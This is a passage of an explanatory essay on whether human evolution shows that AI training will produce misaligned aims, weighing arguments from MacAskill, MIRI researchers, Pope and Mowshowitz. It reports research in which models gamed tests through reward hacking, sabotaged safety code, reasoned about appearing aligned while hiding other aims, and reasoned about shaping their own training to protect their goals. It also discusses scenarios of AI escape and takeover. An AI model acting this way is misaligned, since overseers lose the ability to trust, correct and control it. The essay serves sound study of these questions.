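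These creatures and programs had no aims that anyone needs to worry about, but they show how a measure can fail to capture what its designer wanted. Human evolution can't illustrate this kind of failure because it had no designer. Adding a goal to selection therefore makes another kind of failure possible, but it also gives someone a reason to correct failures.

A third story is closer to the worry about AI. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway. The test environment gave them different inputs from the main one, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. Ofria made the inputs match, but the programs then evolved to speed up only some of the time, so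 some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by checking how fast they copied themselves in the main environment.

None of these programs understood that Ofria was testing them. His filter removed only the programs that were fast during the test, so those that were slow during the test but fast elsewhere left more copies. Lehman and colleagues chose stories that were surprising, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often such things happen. But Ofria's experience shows that a determined experimenter can repeatedly select for good behavior under test conditions and get different behavior outside them.

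### A jump to wider powers and options

Christiano's bred humans stay friendly while their abilities and circumstances remain roughly those of people today. Someone who fears a far more capable AI system can accept this without being reassured. Greater powers put a mind in unfamiliar surroundings and also give it new and better ways of getting what it already wants, many of which don't involve the people who bred it. The essay on dogs gives the example of a superintelligent dog, which might replace humans with more devoted owners.

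This is hard to test for in advance. A company can find out whether its treasurer steals small sums, but it can't hand over control of the whole company to see what the treasurer would do. It could stage a fake opportunity, but a clever treasurer might not believe in it. No fox or hen has ever had an opportunity of this kind, so an animal's good conduct in a cage is little evidence of what it would do with one.

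Christiano replies that training need not include such a jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a drastic leap. The essay on dogs likewise suggests improving a system's alignment and abilities together, pausing often to check its alignment. In a breeding program, each generation would be only a little more capable than the last, and the program's overseers could check for problems before continuing.

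This is a good answer to an objection that assumes people would breed docile foxes and then suddenly make them geniuses. It is less convincing about the options a system has, which can change abruptly even when its intelligence doesn't. A system slightly too weak to escape its developers' control and one just strong enough may think in almost the same way, but only the second can act on a wish to escape. Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, and that an AI takeover could look like an abrupt coup, but he thinks developers can learn from experiments before then. How much they can learn depends partly on whether earlier systems with bad aims reveal those aims, and he accepts that capable systems with many different motives could score well in training.

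The wider-options objection therefore makes tame foxes and peaceful hens less reassuring, but it doesn't show that a breeding program would fail. It also applies whether or not selection has a goal. People could invent contraceptives because their abilities gave them new ways to satisfy old desires, and they could have done the same if a breeder had given them those desires on purpose.

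## What follows if gradient descent has a goal and natural selection does not

As long as developers keep the data and the loss function fixed, gradient descent corrects departures from low loss. Natural selection has no comparable state that it restores. Both claims have exceptions, but suppose they had none, so that training had a goal in whatever sense of the word one chooses and selection did not.

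An optimist can argue that evolution had no goal of making people care about fitness, so it did not fail at one, and that developers, who do try to shape what AI systems care about, have no reason to expect the same outcome. A pessimist can argue that if training has a goal, an AI system can defect from it, which makes the danger clearer for AI than for humans. A third view is that a process need not pass its goal on to what it produces, so the difference does little to settle whether AI systems will be misaligned.

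### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the optimist's argument in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* posted on X in 2025. He thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, or for showing that developers don't automatically get what they trained for in new conditions. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. His main reason is that evolution "wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense" to produce beings that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas "we will be doing the equivalent of that".

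MacAskill adds that developers have tools that selection lacked. They can watch a system in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behavior. They can shape a single mind throughout its training, whereas selection could only pick among genomes. They can also partly inspect the system's inner workings and train against a general desire for power or replication, which evolution favored. Still, he has put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and calls it enormously important.

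One forum commenter goes further and argues that the human case involves no failure of generalization, because nobody had a goal or behavior in mind that was supposed to generalize.

MacAskill is right that evolution never failed at alignment, since it never attempted it. But his objection only removes a piece of evidence that alignment is difficult, without providing any evidence against that claim. Similarly, if measles breaks out in a town that has never vaccinated anyone, the outbreak isn't a failed vaccination campaign, but it also doesn't show that vaccination would have worked. To find that out, we would have to study the vaccine. MacAskill's optimism likewise has to rest on evidence about the tools we have for aligning AI.

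One of two MIRI researchers who published replies accepts that engineers have tools that evolution didn't, but doubts that these would be enough if companies raced to build superintelligence. The researcher uses evolution to illustrate one specific point, that the link between what a process trains for and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is complicated and depends on accidents. The researcher also argues, without relying on evolution, that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance out at good performance, that existing AI systems show signs of such a jumble, and that developers' repairs seem to hide the symptoms without fixing the causes. For example, a model that researchers have worked hard to keep well behaved may misbehave as soon as users switch to Portuguese.

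If that is right, trying could even create false confidence, because a developer who sees the patch work in English may stop looking for failures. But the reply offers the Portuguese case as an illustration, without data, and the whole reply depends on how AI systems respond to repairs.

The other researcher agrees with MacAskill about what evolution wasn't doing and that careful training could make a system somewhat robust to new conditions, but doubts that anyone will take enough care. A serious attempt would start from a fairly simple, well-understood goal that wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if the system gained far more power than expected. Developers would train the system in many environments, some of them hostile. They would then test it in entirely new ones, chosen in advance for being strange, and start from scratch if it failed. The researcher predicts that the company that builds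 the first artificial general intelligence will not focus on this, and offers to bet on it. MacAskill's "we will be" then becomes a forecast about how companies will behave, and human evolution is not evidence about that.

Some defenders of the book reply instead that its analogy covers only a single run of gradient descent, while much of MacAskill's list involves people who look at the results and intervene. On this view, the developers rather than the training method are trying to achieve a goal, and that distinction matters for all three inferences.

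### What developers want, what the loss scores and where training heads

Suppose a company builds a system to recommend doses of medicine. Its developers want safe doses for every patient, including patients unlike any they have seen. They write a loss function that compares each recommended dose with the correct one, then run gradient descent on a thousand past cases.

| | What it concerns | Whether it covers new conditions |
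|---|---|---|
| The developers' goal | Safe doses for all patients | Yes |
| The loss | How far a dose is from the correct one | Only where someone can supply the correct dose |
| The target of gradient descent | Low average loss on the thousand cases | No |

MacAskill's statement is true of the developers' goal. It isn't true of gradient descent, even if we grant that gradient descent has a goal, because each adjustment depends only on the cases that developers have supplied:

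$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla \ell(\theta, x_i)$$

Here $\ell(\theta, x_i)$ is the loss on case $x_i$ and $N$ is the number of cases. A patient who isn't among the cases contributes nothing to the sum, however much the developers care about her.

Suppose the right dose depends on body weight, but a rule based on age gives the same answer in all thousand training cases. A network that goes by age and one that goes by weight have the same loss. The age rule will give the wrong dose to an unusually small child, and nothing in training discourages it. Suppose the developers add ten such children to the data, and each wrong dose has a loss of 1. The age rule's average loss rises to 10/1,010, or about 0.01, while the weight rule's stays at zero, so training starts to favor the weight rule.

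The developers wanted doses based on weight all along. That goal is why they thought of adding the ten children, but it had no effect on the sum until they added them. A developer's goal therefore affects new conditions by turning some of them into training conditions. Developers can do a great deal this way, but only with conditions they think of and can reproduce.

Correction also stops when training does. After the last update the parameters are fixed, so the system handles unfamiliar cases with whatever rule it has. Developers can collect the failures and train it again, but correction then happens only as fast as they notice problems. If a system keeps learning while people use it, correction continues, but towards whatever the new feedback measures.

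Developers are also said to have an advantage over evolution because they can give more feedback. One forum commenter argues that human goals for AI are specified much more densely than evolution's very sparse rewards. Someone else doubts this, since inclusive fitness is roughly the number of grandchildren, which takes about fifty years to count. The first seems to mean how often feedback arrives, and the second how well the goal is defined. A network can get feedback millions of times in the time it takes a person to have one grandchild, which is a large advantage. But nobody knows how to count honesty the way one can count grandchildren, and if developers use a poor measure of it, frequent feedback can make a system very good at the wrong thing.

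### Whether a goal makes the danger clearer

Developers do give an AI system a standard to defect from, as the pessimist says, but that isn't a reason to expect more defection. A town that introduces a speed limit makes speeding possible without making anyone drive faster. If anything, a definite standard helps, because developers can measure departures from it and try to reduce them.

It also matters whether a system defects from the goal of its training process or from the goal of its developers, because we would sometimes want it to defect from the former. If developers reward a system for passing tests, and a flaw in the tests lets useless code pass, a system that refuses to exploit the flaw scores worse but serves its developers better.

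The pessimist's better argument concerns deception. No early human could have gained anything by pretending to care about fitness, because nobody was checking, whereas developers do check what their systems aim at. If developers reward signs of good aims and retrain systems that show bad ones, a system with other aims has a reason to hide them, provided that it understands its situation. Ofria's self-copying programs came to behave differently under test without understanding anything, and a system that did understand could do so more flexibly. An overseer with a goal can correct a system, but the system can also deceive the overseer. Evolution illustrates neither, so evidence for this danger has to come from AI.

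### Why a goal need not pass to the product

A potter's desire to make a beautiful vase doesn't give the vase a desire to be beautiful. Vases can't want anything, but a maker's goal doesn't automatically pass to a product with aims of its own either.

One thought experiment replaces evolution, which had no intentions, with an engineer called Ev who designs human drives on purpose. She chooses taste receptors that suit the food available at the time, and adds an urge to explore so that people will get to know their surroundings. Both are sensible designs, but Ev doesn't foresee ice cream and cola, or people who satisfy the urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev corresponds to AI developers, and a person's learning during life corresponds to AI training.

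Ev's intentions make no difference to how the drives turn out in a world full of cola, but they would if she could watch people drink it and then redesign their taste receptors. AI developers can do something like that. So the third inference needs a qualification, because although a goal doesn't pass to the product by itself, a person with a goal can keep checking the product and changing it.

A reviewer of the 2025 book argues that evolution selected for fitness, not for organisms that explicitly care about fitness. Had there been strong selection for the belief that fitness is what matters, the reviewer argues, people would presumably have acquired it. But selection could favor a belief only through what the believers did, and the same is true of gradient descent. Developers can reward a system for saying that it cares about people, but a system that says so for some other reason gets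 the same reward. In an example from the book's online supplement, an AI that learns to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colors, any of which would get the barn painted.

The same reviewer makes a stronger point about degree. Even in ancestral conditions, animals did not consistently do what was best for their fitness, whereas reinforcement learning has produced systems that rarely make mistakes in training. If developers penalize attempts to harm people much more heavily than other faults, the reviewer expects such attempts to be rare. That expectation is reasonable for situations like those in training. It also shows that "need not pass" is a much weaker claim than "usually doesn't pass", and we can't tell from the asymmetry which is nearer the truth.

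### Predicting from mechanism

We could also compare how the two processes work instead of comparing their goals. Quintin Pope does this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. The essay mainly argues against Soares's prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good conduct fails to keep up. People who make this prediction often point out that human abilities grew dramatically in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

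Pope attributes the explosion to culture. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection makes one. Humans reduce this loss by teaching their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in the culture, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

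Developers don't train AI systems by running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result, making one small change to the starting conditions and beginning again. Pope says that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, they would have to create a learner whose own training signal doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that shapes it, and let it run without supervision.

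Pope illustrates this with a car company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers are alarmed until they learn that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. They can then infer nothing about their own cars from the explosions. Elsewhere, Pope calls inferences from biological evolution to machine learning "only slightly less absurd" than inferences from dairy products to cheesy humor.

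Pope applies the same reasoning to aims. A modern person's brain learned from scratch in the modern environment, not in the ancestral one. So ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data than like one system trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one, which is how people usually describe them. Ancestral and modern humans unsurprisingly behave differently, but the difference doesn't show what one trained system does when its surroundings change.

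Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He doubts that it matters whether developers create the inner learner deliberately, as long as it exists. He also sees no need for a factor of billions if the learner is better at the relevant tasks than whatever is supposed to control it. On EVO-Inc., he answers that if a leading carmaker had used landmines as hubcaps, we would have learned something about how far to trust carmakers.

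The idea of separate training runs doesn't reassure him either. If the outcome depends entirely on the inner learner, the data and the conditions, developers who keep changing all of these should expect the outcome to keep changing too. He also points out that reproduction still constrains human culture. Past monastic movements, for example, limited their own size because they were bad at reproducing. Selection still acts on us, but culture now changes too fast relative to a human lifetime for selection to keep up, and far more people live in cultures that are bad for reproductive fitness.

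Mowshowitz argues mainly from a counterfactual in which civilization took millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability, and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He thinks it would be crazy for discovering this not to change our expectations about AI. If it would change them, what we actually observe must be evidence in the opposite direction.

In a rejoinder, Pope puts the disagreement in terms of probability. According to Pope, Soares thinks the human leap was nearly certain if there is a general cause of such leaps and very unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way, because culture was enough to produce it. Suppose we start out thinking that a general cause is as likely as not, and that such a cause would certainly have produced the leap. After we learn of the leap, our confidence in a general cause should depend on how likely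 the leap was without one.

| Chance of the human leap without a general cause | Belief in a general cause afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Mowshowitz's principle is correct, but the change in belief it guarantees can be small. In the middle row, the belief rises by 6 percentage points. Pope regards the world in Mowshowitz's counterfactual as nearly impossible, which puts him in the bottom row. Mowshowitz later agreed that if the human outcome was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable instead of citing the outcome. He added that these mechanisms weren't obvious to most people beforehand.

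The same calculation works for aims. Even if minds usually adopted the criterion that shaped them whenever this was feasible, humans would probably have failed to adopt theirs, because their ancestors had no concept of fitness and a genome has little room to specify one. The human case therefore falls somewhere near the middle row, as weak evidence about AI. The probabilities depend on what genes can encode and what ancestors could understand, so we can estimate them without knowing whether selection had a goal.

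Pope's point about separate training runs seems only half right. A modern brain is a new run, but the genome isn't. Selection shaped the genome in one environment, and in another it now builds brains that are less effective at spreading it. That is still divergence, and it is enough for the existence claim. It less closely resembles a single network with fixed parameters in an unfamiliar situation, so it is a poor guide to how far such a network will depart from its training. A commenter asked Pope whether letting models reason at length before they answer, a newer practice, has brought back some of the two-level structure he thought AI lacked. It may have, because much of the work now happens between parameter updates. But developers can read and score that reasoning, while natural selection involved no comparable inspection of thoughts.

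Mechanisms also yield testable predictions. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expects that none of the advances would badly disrupt any of the techniques. He suggests testing randomly chosen pairs from the 88 possible. Mowshowitz replies that success at present levels of ability is only slight evidence, because the worry was always that the techniques would fail later. The test is still worth running, but it can't settle what happens at levels of ability that no AI has reached.

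### Experiments on trained systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that those who expect AI to destroy the world give them "no standard argument to respond to". Experiments on neural networks partly answer this complaint, because they can show that a claim about how training affects a network's aims is false.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early example. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skillfully. The same study includes the mouse that kept going to the upper right corner after the cheese had moved.

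This supports the third inference. The researchers wanted the network to reach the coin, and they rewarded it for that rather than for going right. But the reward never distinguished the two during training, and the network learned to go right instead. The optimist can point out that when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it. But they could do this because they already knew which confusion to look for. The networks were also tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a large language model would pursue.

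In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a large language model. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a signal that the test software would count as success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in training, choosing ones where such cheats would work.

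The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while having other aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well there, but it stayed misaligned in some programming tasks.

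When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward, the training method and the rewarded behavior were the same in both cases, but what the model became depended on what the cheating meant in context. This is strong support for the claim that the goal of a training process doesn't determine the aims of its product.

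The study also offers some support for the other two inferences. The cheating was consistent with the reward but departed from what the developers wanted, and as the pessimist says, they could recognize that departure only because they wanted something. But they also found an easy remedy by experiment, which selection could never have done. The percentages don't measure how common any of this is in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks where cheating was rewarded.

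In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

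This affects how reassuring it is that training corrects itself. Gradient descent adjusts a network according to its behavior. If the network chooses its behavior partly to influence that adjustment, the correction no longer depends only on how well the network does the task. Nothing similar happened in human evolution, since no ancestor behaved well in order to keep selection from changing its descendants' desires. The finding therefore supports the pessimist's argument about deception, but only weakly, because the reasoning was occasional, its apparent purpose was benign, and the reasoning a model writes out may not be what determines its actions.

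The optimist's best evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in August 2026. They had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

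Natural selection has no counterpart to people deciding that sycophancy is bad, finding a way to measure it and having agents look for remedies. The work shows that deliberate attempts to fix a failure can succeed and that AI may make them easier. But the failures were "well-characterized", as the title says, meaning that people had already recognized them and knew how to measure them, and the agents worked on them in small models. The 2025 book's case for difficulty depends mainly on failures that appear late, after a system has reflected on its aims or gained new powers, and a score on ten known failures doesn't measure those.

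These results show that training can produce aims its developers didn't want, so evolution is no longer needed to establish this. CoinRun is more direct evidence than evolution because someone trained that system for a purpose. Evolution also can't be used to estimate how often this will happen, since small changes to the data or the instructions altered the outcome so much in these experiments. Humans are the only example of a generally intelligent mind that acquires vast new powers and keeps using them for many generations, which no experiment has reproduced. Researchers can use that example to choose what to test for, such as drives that look harmless until someone finds a new way to satisfy them, but each idea then needs evidence from AI systems.
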